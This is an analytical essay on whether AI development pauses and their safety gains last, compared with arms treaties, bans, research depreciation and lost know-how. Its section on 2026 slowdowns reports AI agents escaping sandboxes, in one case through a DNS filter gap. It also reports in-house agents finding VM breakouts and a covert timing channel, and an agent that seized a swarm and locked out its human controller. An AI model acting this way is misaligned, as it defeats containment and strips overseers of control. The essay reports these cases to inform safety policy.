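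If inattention is what protects laws, it would probably not protect limits on AI. Companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI are unlikely to forget a cap on their largest models, and each new model would put the cap back in the news. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent when they affected more people directly, had more news coverage beforehand, or could be expected to attract more interest afterwards. He describes the last effect as real but not dramatic. His forecasts of budget effects are also a poor measure of commercial pressure, because a law that costs a state little can still ruin a company.

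Policies that are easy to adjust up or down also seem to persist less. When Congress rejected a proposal, it often passed a weaker version later, and taxes show a similar pattern. A cap on computing power is about as adjustable as a tax. Legislators who would never repeal it might still raise the limit a little every year until it no longer restrained anyone. A study of whether some version of the law is in force would probably still count the cap as surviving.

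Freitas-Groff measured whether policies stayed on the books. One commenter asked whether he could also measure their results, such as the number of hens in cages after a cage ban, but nobody in the discussion had such data. Freitas-Groff thinks policies last so long that their effects may depend more on technology than on politics. If so, better algorithms could make a cap on AI training useless long before anyone repealed it. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen unless research is also banned.

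### A treaty with an expiry date

Treaties with a fixed term are easier to lose than laws. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers, took effect in 2011 for ten years. In 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026).

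By then the treaty had lost much of its monitoring, because Russia had stopped taking part in inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Over the treaty's lifetime the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *the U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). In Gan's model, countries stop cooperating when the burden of monitoring outweighs its benefit. In this case inspections stopped for political reasons and the limits stayed in force for several more years, so an agreement can continue for a while with weaker monitoring than the model requires.

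Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits while the countries worked on a replacement, but Donald Trump turned him down. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal not to do anything drastic for six months. Ten months after the treaty expired, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) found that there were still no negotiations. The association campaigns for arms control and is sharply critical of Trump, but the basic facts are not disputed. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in China on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not agree to any limits.

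Part of the difficulty is that Trump wants a new agreement to include China, which was never in the treaty and whose arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits when the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. An AI agreement between two leading countries could run into the same problem with a third.

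The end of the treaty did not immediately undo what it had achieved. At the height of the Cold War, each side had around 12,000 warheads pointed at the other, and a series of treaties reduced that number over several decades. NPR reported that experts did not expect an immediate arms race but thought one could develop over time. Both countries can add warheads to their existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles, and the Arms Control Association wants them to promise not to. In the terms used for AI, some of the delay survives the reversal, and how much depends on what the countries have kept in storage.

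The 1963 treaty has no end date, so a government that wants to leave has to announce its withdrawal and take the blame. New START had an end date, and it ended because two governments failed to agree on a replacement. An expiry date also draws attention back to an issue, which is when a policy is most vulnerable, according to Freitas-Groff. Some fixed-term policies do last, as the yearly drilling bans show, but Congress could renew those by itself, whereas renewing a treaty requires every party to agree at the same time.

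### Whether other technologies caught up

A delay might outlast the restraint that caused it if progress then resumes at its old speed. People who expect catch-up in AI usually have a compute overhang in mind, and AI Impacts looked for something similar in other technologies. It searched two collections of data on technological progress, one with 135 entries and one with 21 detailed case studies, for a total of several hundred graphs. It looked for cases in which an outside cause, such as a war or a law, paused a steady trend, and an input that improved during the pause then allowed unusually fast growth back towards the old trend. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

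The study's answer is "No." The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war work, and apart from one improvement in 1947 it did not really resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime because air forces wanted jets, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. Once drivers began using them, the record rose from about 407 miles an hour in 1963 to just over 600 in 1965. This catch-up fell slightly short of the old trend and soon stopped.

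Other graphs also show progress stalling and then jumping, but for technical reasons unrelated to policy. The capacity of optical cables stalled because of a problem that engineers could only solve by making three changes at once. Particle accelerators improved in bursts because each design reached its limits before physicists invented the next.

US Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest example of a full ban that a government later lifted. During those years, factories elsewhere kept producing alcohol and general manufacturing methods improved. If this had created an overhang, alcohol might have become much cheaper as soon as the ban ended. The study found no comparable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

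Nuclear power offers a more indirect argument. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. People who want looser rules predict that costs could fall by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level, not by the factor of roughly a million that continuing the old trend to the present would imply. This is evidence only of what advocates believe, and according to the study, the trend probably would not have lasted so long.

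AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Even a temporary ban makes a technology look unpromising, so investors put their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. Investment may recover quickly when the ban ends, but training people takes longer. A ban can also slow the development of a technology's inputs, as it might with AI chips, whereas the builders of record-breaking cars had no effect on the market for the jet engines they used.

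On this view, progress after an AI pause would probably resume at its old speed or more slowly, and most of the delay would last. This is a useful correction to the assumption that progress always catches up after a pause, but the evidence is too limited to support the study's firm "No". Very few technologies have gone through a pause imposed from outside while their main input continued to improve, which is the situation people worry about in AI. The land speed record did, and it partly caught up. Most of the other graphs had no such pause, so they aren't evidence of what would follow one.

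Commenters on the study's forum version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case of overhang. The reply was that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation and that the other great powers did not show the same pattern. The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 may be a better candidate. Scientists kept designing weapons throughout the moratorium, so they had plenty to test when it ended. But the number of tests also depends on politics and is a poor measure of how much the weapons improved.

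It is also hard to know how fast a technology would have advanced if nobody had held it back. AI Impacts points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. No law forbade the work, and about 300,000 Americans were dying of bacterial illnesses every year. If a government had banned penicillin research for those eleven years, historians might credit the ban with a delay that would have happened anyway.

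## How AI slowdowns from 2023 to 2026 held up

So far, AI companies have stopped for days or weeks, while nuclear powers and oil companies have operated under limits for years at a time. The table lists the main cases up to early December 2026.

| Restraint | Announced length | Actual length | Condition for ending | What rivals did meanwhile | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months | None | Six months to pass, with shared safety rules written by then | Every leading lab carried on | None under a pause |
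| Anthropic's pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind, September 2023 | Open-ended | Dropped after 29 months without an announced pause | Adequate safeguards | Published safety frameworks of their own | Stronger protections against misuse |
| OpenAI's pause in some training, August 2026 | Two weeks | Two weeks | Higher internal security standards | Meta pressed ahead | Hardened research systems, wider monitoring |
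| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models, September 2026 | No fixed length | 5 to 11 days | A closed security gap and further tests | None publicly joined the pause | Searches for escape routes, software fixes |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | No fixed length | Successor out by late November | None made public | Google released Gemini Neon | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next large training run, planned for November 2026 | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 | Better security and alignment | Google and OpenAI released new models | More than 100 extra staff moved to safety |

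A pause worked if it lasted until developers met its condition, however short it was. Anthropic's pledge is the only commitment in the table that was clearly dropped under pressure before its condition was met. By OpenAI's own account, its two training pauses ended on the terms it had set.

### An ignored letter and an unused pledge

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, wanted the labs to use that time to agree on safety rules, and wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

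Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. That was a business decision, and it makes the letter's potential effect hard to judge because some of the delay would have happened anyway. Even a pause that every lab observed might have added less than six months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the letter came too early to be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models far more informative, and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent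 it on alignment.

Amodei, who heads a company that would have to slow down, is making the same argument for late delay as Larsen and colleagues. The argument is convenient for him, since Anthropic was among the labs covered by the letter's call to stop. He also leaves out what governments might have done with six months in 2023, although he agrees that society needs time to deliberate about AI.

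In its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer intends to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, and Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development.

Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge, so dropping it did not undo any delay. It did remove a commitment that might have mattered later, with more dangerous models. The policy did lead to some safety work while it lasted. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the use of its models for weapons of mass destruction, because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the level at which the policy required them.

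### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) without their usual safeguards. It expected the agents to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment, but they escaped through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally, and that it wanted time to meet the necessary standards. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on models it meant to release, and used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August,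 according to a later OpenAI post.

The improvements didn't stop another agent from getting out of a sandbox, which Kahn (2026) reported in late September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. OpenAI's original incident report and its statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), both give 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably missing a zero.

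India.com described the escape in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training*. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that OpenAI's monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

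OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. The pause lasted between five and eleven days. It began between 20 September and 26 September, when Kahn reported it, and training resumed on 1 October.

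In that time OpenAI set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. They found no internet route that they could easily use without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, but they did find previously unknown software flaws, ways to break out of virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate an agent from the real one), and a way for agents to signal each other through the timing of a processor's memory. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left a few services connected for jobs such as logging, and that its agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

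OpenAI fixed many of these problems and reported them to the makers of the software, which should help other companies too. The fixes stayed in place when training resumed. Most of this work concerned containment, though, which makes it harder for a misaligned agent to do damage without making the agent any less misaligned.

OpenAI set its own condition for resuming, which was to fix one gap and test further, and decided for itself when it had met it. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to NDTV. The findings show how little the condition required, but not that OpenAI restarted too soon, since the condition didn't require finding every flaw and no search does.

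One restriction has outlasted the pause. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will remain until better safeguards justify broader access. OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met the condition or dropped it. The restriction probably causes little delay. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, and it has built an offline version for its agents to practise on.

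Both pauses were partial. The August pause applied only to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and the only resumed work mentioned in OpenAI's October statement is reinforcement learning and running models. Researchers who can't run one kind of training can still plan, write code and prepare data for it, so they make up some of the lost time when training restarts.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

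On 28 September, while training was still on hold, reports emerged that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns, and the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

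Around Thanksgiving, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, mentioned that OpenAI had already released a successor, Astra 6.2, along with another model, Sol 6.2. If Astra 6.2 is at least as capable as the model OpenAI shelved, customers waited at most about eight weeks longer for that level of capability. The decision may have delayed the frontier even less, because a company can still use a withheld model internally and apply what it has learned to the next one.

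Whether the condition was met or the concern was dropped depends on how Astra 6.2 behaves. thezvi quotes one early user, Sy Campos, whose company ran a swarm of agents. After content filters stopped the lead agent, an Astra 6.2 agent took over the swarm, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling it. This is a single anecdote about an unusual set-up, but it describes the kind of behaviour that reportedly kept GPT-6.1 off the market.

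Google released Gemini Neon that autumn rather than wait. Mowshowitz called the feedback remarkably positive, and one programmer he quoted said Neon had solved problems no other model could.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Although Anthropic had dropped its pledge nine months earlier, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security first.

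Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. If they stay in those roles, the safety work will continue to benefit after January. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which makes the models harder to steal. It had begun to assess, before using major new algorithms in training, whether they would make its models harder to monitor.

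Anthropic won't keep all of the delay from its six-week pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is continuing smaller-scale research during the pause, and that Amodei expects this to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. He may also extend the pause if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. In Gan's equation for AI progress, a six-week halt by every developer at the start of takeoff delays progress by only about two weeks, because computing power keeps growing. A halt by one company would presumably delay it less.

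A six-week delay is still a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Mathur reports that Amodei said only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also announced the delay only eleven days after going public, having raised $81.3 billion from investors who presumably want new products.

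In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the stock listing to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. A modest delay is consistent with either reading, so what happens in January will be better evidence. If Anthropic isn't ready then and waits longer, that would be the first clear case of an AI company extending a delay under commercial pressure.

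The September essay had already rejected a full stop in favour of what Amodei calls pacing, which means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders check the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will do great good, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains how he would find that out. The written pledge of 2023 did include tests meant to settle the question.

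### Slowing down by law

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary delays to be enough and wants Congress to require delays. His five principles for a law are risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. Under such a law, a government agency could block the training or release of a model it judged too dangerous.

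Two of these would directly slow development. Under one, UA.News reports, a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later models for an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much weaker version, keeping each new model out of capability research for its first 14 days. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so this slows their work without stopping it.

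A law could limit the overall pace of AI development by capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or by forbidding them to train or deploy models beyond a certain capability level without the right safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach. A cap on computing power would do more to prevent catch-up after a pause, but a capability limit would still apply to a model that needed less computing power.

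OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want flexible, tiered limits on how far AI can surpass people. To move up a tier, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the next tier's risks, starting with evidence that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The proposal doesn't cover the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

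Both proposals let companies advance as safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this gives firms a reason to keep holding back, which a pause with a fixed end does not. Both companies would also have to follow any limits that others set, and neither has yet shown that it would follow one it disagreed with.

Proposed AI rules have met more resistance in American politics. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would suit it. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting leaked in October 2026. After criticism, including over whether federal rules would override state rules, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

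Two members of the House introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reports in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that safety advocates mostly liked the bill but worried that it would override some state laws before the federal system was ready.

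### Government measures that changed course

Freitas-Groff found that laws tend to last, but much of American AI policy rests on executive decisions, which a president can reverse in a day. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that made companies report to the government when they trained models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it almost 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had no condition for ending, so this was a reversal. It undid little delay, because the order had required companies to report their work but not to slow it.

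Some of the policy came back in another form. The government's institute for testing AI models survived under a new name, and by July 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Transformer, described Trump's administration as running "a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI". Some defeated referendum measures also came back, but dangerous new models seem to have done more than persistent campaigners to revive the AI policy.

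American controls on selling advanced chips to China have changed more often. The government introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the rules. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule covering most of the world just before companies had to comply. In April of that year it also stopped sales to China of the H20, another weakened Nvidia chip, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

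These reversals came amid lobbying by Nvidia and trade talks with China, not because a preset condition for ending the controls had been met. But the most advanced chips are still off limits, and supporters in Congress have tried to strengthen the controls. One bill would stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power remotely, and another would require advanced chips to verify their location.

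Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In leaked comments to investors, which Transformer reported in July 2026, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000, or 8 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. He had some reason to blame a shortage, since he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek was behind, but Huawei's limited output supports his account. The shortage also continued for at least seven months after the decision to allow H200 sales.

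Evasion weakens the effect of the controls. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released a strong model called Kimi K3 that same July. According to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, the company trained it on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models. The controls also give Chinese firms a reason to build their own chip industry, so a delay that lasts three years might reverse after ten.

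Export controls slow the followers but not the leaders, so they don't by themselves delay dangerous AI, whose arrival date depends on the leaders. Their value for safety is that a country with a longer lead can pause for longer without being overtaken. Amodei wants to keep the controls while American companies slow down, which would use the lead in this way. If the leaders keep racing, the controls give them a commercial and military advantage but hardly any time for safety research.

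The European Union postponed parts of its AI Act before companies had to follow them. The Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect six days before that date and moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay was partly a practical adjustment, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and partly a retreat under pressure from industry, which had lobbied for more time. It changed little about the arrival of dangerous AI, because the duties concern how people use AI in particular settings. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models stayed in force.

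In September 2026, Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The US and Chinese governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development.

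The accord also encourages independent evaluation, the part of Amodei's plan that companies have gone furthest in adopting. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. By December, thezvi found, both companies had given evaluators some access but not full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Neither has withdrawn its promise, but without full access, evaluators will find it harder to tell whether the next pause ends because its condition has been met.

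## How research knowledge is lost, replaced and built on in other fields

The software fixes OpenAI made during training pauses outlasted the pauses. This fits the intuition that findings outlast delays, but a few months is too short to test it. AI safety is a young field, so better evidence comes from industries and sciences where people have tracked what happened to research over decades.

### When a firm stops earning from an idea

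Economists often treat research as a kind of capital. Spending on it builds up a stock of knowledge, and part of that stock loses its value every year. They have traditionally assumed a loss of 15 percent a year. At that rate, a finding loses half its value in a little over four years and four fifths in ten.

The true rate is hard to measure because firms rarely sell old research. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated it from patent fees. In several European countries, owners had to pay a fee every year to keep a patent in force, and the fee rose as the patent aged. An owner who stopped paying presumably expected the patent to earn less than the fee. Pakes and Schankerman used the share of patents that owners dropped at each age to calculate that a patent's revenue falls by about 25 percent a year.

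Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, used American firms' research spending from 1987 to 2008 to estimate how quickly research loses value. They assumed that firms invest to maximise expected profit, then found the rate of loss that best explained the spending. Their rates were generally above 15 percent a year and varied between industries. When the US national accounts began counting research as investment in 2013, they wrote off pharmaceutical research at 10 percent a year and computer hardware research at 40 percent. Estimates also depend heavily on the method, and *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) warns that they differ widely.

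If safety findings lost value at 40 percent a year, only 8 percent would be left after five years. But these rates measure how fast a firm's earnings from its research decline. Pakes and Schankerman distinguished that decline from physical wear in a 1979 working paper. A machine that wears out produces less for everyone. When a drug's patent expires and competitors copy it, the inventor's profits fall sharply, yet the drug works as well as before and more patients can afford it. Similarly, a safety method that every AI company adopts might give its inventor no commercial advantage while protecting far more people than it did at first.

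How long a finding stays useful to others matters more for safety research. Caballero and Jaffe (1993) came closer to estimating this by using patent citations, which show inventors drawing on earlier inventions. They found that old ideas lost their usefulness for new inventions at about 3 percent a year early in the twentieth century and about 12 percent a year by 1990. They also estimated that new products displaced the profits of old ones at an average of 2 to 7 percent a year in the 1970s. So an idea can stop helping other inventors before or after it stops making money for its owner.

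Citations can exaggerate the loss, because people stop citing an idea once it is in textbooks. In the earlier deadline example, if safety findings did lose 12 percent of their remaining value with each year of AI progress, ten years of steady work would leave about 5.6 years' worth of useful findings at the deadline. The loss could be greater, because AI has been changing faster than most of the technologies in those patents.

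### Skills that leave with the workers

Some knowledge is never recorded in a patent or paper because it consists of what a group has learned to do. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied how long such knowledge lasts, using Lockheed's records of the labour spent on each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984.

Workers usually get faster as they build more of the same aircraft. Lockheed's 112th L-1011 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Hours per plane then rose, peaking at plane 181 in 1980. Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so the company had laid off experienced workers and later trained new ones. Its union contract made this worse, because senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up, and a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

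Benkard modelled the firm's experience, E, as a stock that shrinks every month and grows with each plane:

E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + planes just completed.

A firm that keeps 96 percent of its experience each month has 61 percent of it left after a year. The labour needed to build a plane is proportional to E^(−0.63), where E is the firm's experience, so doubling experience cuts labour by about 35 percent. On these figures, a firm that stopped production for two years would restart with 38 percent of its experience and need about 85 percent more labour for each plane.

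Lockheed's experience also carried over poorly to a new version of the aircraft. The L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout, and Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the work was the same as on the older model. The first L-1011-500 therefore needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old type would have. A safety team's practical skills may likewise transfer poorly between generations of AI models that differ much more than these two aircraft did.

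Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski later argued that Benkard had overstated forgetting. Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011) reports that they studied strikes at Lockheed and at its competitor McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked as economists. Costs rose a little around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. They also built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft whose owners took parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any organisational forgetting, and it reduced the apparent role of forgetting at Lockheed too.

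The strikes are a weak test of forgetting, because managers keep working through a strike and most of the workers come back, unlike after a mass layoff. The parts shortages are a more serious objection. Benkard had checked for an effect from a 1977 strike and found none, but parts shortages could raise labour hours in much the same way as a lack of experience. The critics also lacked direct data on Lockheed's shortages and used a proxy. Still, the estimated loss of 39 percent a year is probably too high, though neither side thinks firms forget nothing.

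Knowledge that one firm loses can also survive at another. A machinist who leaves Lockheed for Boeing takes the skill along. This partly reconciles Benkard's result with Ord's view that trained people stay useful for longer than specific findings. A safety researcher who moves to another company can remain valuable, but the team they left may no longer be able to run its own tests.

### Fogbank

Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on history and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons depend on both kinds of knowledge. They concluded that if designers retired without training successors,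 nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent some of what the designers knew.

The United States came close to a small test of this idea with Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. It last made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

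NNSA knew this was a risk. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in a small pilot plant that was still standing, and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and the agency moved the pilot plant's money to other work. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the final batches turned out to have problems.

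According to a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from old records but produced a purer material than the original. This caused the problem because the old version had needed an impurity to work. The original makers hadn't known this, so better records of what they knew would not have helped. The new team learned to add the right amount of the impurity deliberately, and so understood the process better than the original makers had.

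The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice. GAO put much of the blame on management, since the factory's delay alone was almost exactly as long as the programme's. NNSA denied losing the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it conceded only that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work.

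The agency recovered the lost Fogbank knowledge at a small cost for a programme with a budget in the billions, although the case is often told as a story about vanished knowledge. Some surviving records and a pilot plant helped. Computer models had also improved enough by 2007 for the substitute to be assessed with more confidence than in 2000, so general scientific progress partly made up for the lost skill. The main lesson for safety research is that recovery may take too long. A year spent recovering a method is tolerable when it only delays a warhead, but might not be when a dangerous AI system is about to be finished. Preserving know-how also takes continuing effort, such as the archives, training and other work that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes.

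Forgetting can also make restraint last longer. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse. If a ban on training advanced AI lasted long enough for teams to break up, developers would catch up more slowly afterward because they would have to relearn part of the work. This supports AI Impacts' view that progress after a ban may resume slowly. Forgetting would have little effect in a six-week pause, when everyone keeps their job. Published methods for building AI would also survive a ban, as would published safety findings.

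### When somebody else was close behind

A finding can last for centuries and still have made little difference if others would soon have found it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In a survey Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, most academic scientists said others had beaten them to publishing a result at least once. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show that duplication is common, but they can't give its rate because nobody counts the discoveries made only once. They also rarely show how much later the second discovery came.

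Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped!*, measured the competition more carefully in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Teams deposit a finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. If two teams deposit the same structure before either is public, neither could have copied the other, and the database records who was first. The losing teams were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish than the winners, but their papers received about 20 percent fewer citations.

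In these races the winner brought the result forward by months at most, since the other team had already finished. The second paper still received about 45 percent of the two papers' combined citations, perhaps because a second determination of the same structure gives scientists more reason to trust the first. A safety test that two teams have developed independently might likewise deserve more trust.

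Hill and Stein selected only cases in which a finding had a competitor, so the races can't show how often that happens. In related work, they found that the most promising structures attracted the most competition, and that teams finished them faster but did them less well. This fits Christiano's view that reinforcement learning from human feedback was so important that someone else would have developed it. It also suggests that racing for safety results that everyone already considers urgent lowers the quality of the work.

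A research group's contribution then depends mostly on the findings that nobody else was pursuing. Suppose half of a group's findings come three months earlier than they would have without the group, and the other half come five years earlier (both figures are invented). The average lead is about 2.6 years, and nearly all of it comes from the second half. A funder who wants a lasting gain therefore has reason to look for useful problems that others are neglecting.

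Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that a field will advance sooner. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in 1866, but biologists made little use of them until 1900, when several botanists reported similar results. Although his paper survived in libraries for those 34 years, it probably didn't make genetics develop much sooner.

### What people need in order to build on a finding

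A finding may be worth far more than its direct benefit if other researchers use it. This is hard to measure because important findings attract more follow-up work however easy they are to use. Two studies in biology avoided this problem by studying changes in access that had little to do with the importance of the research.

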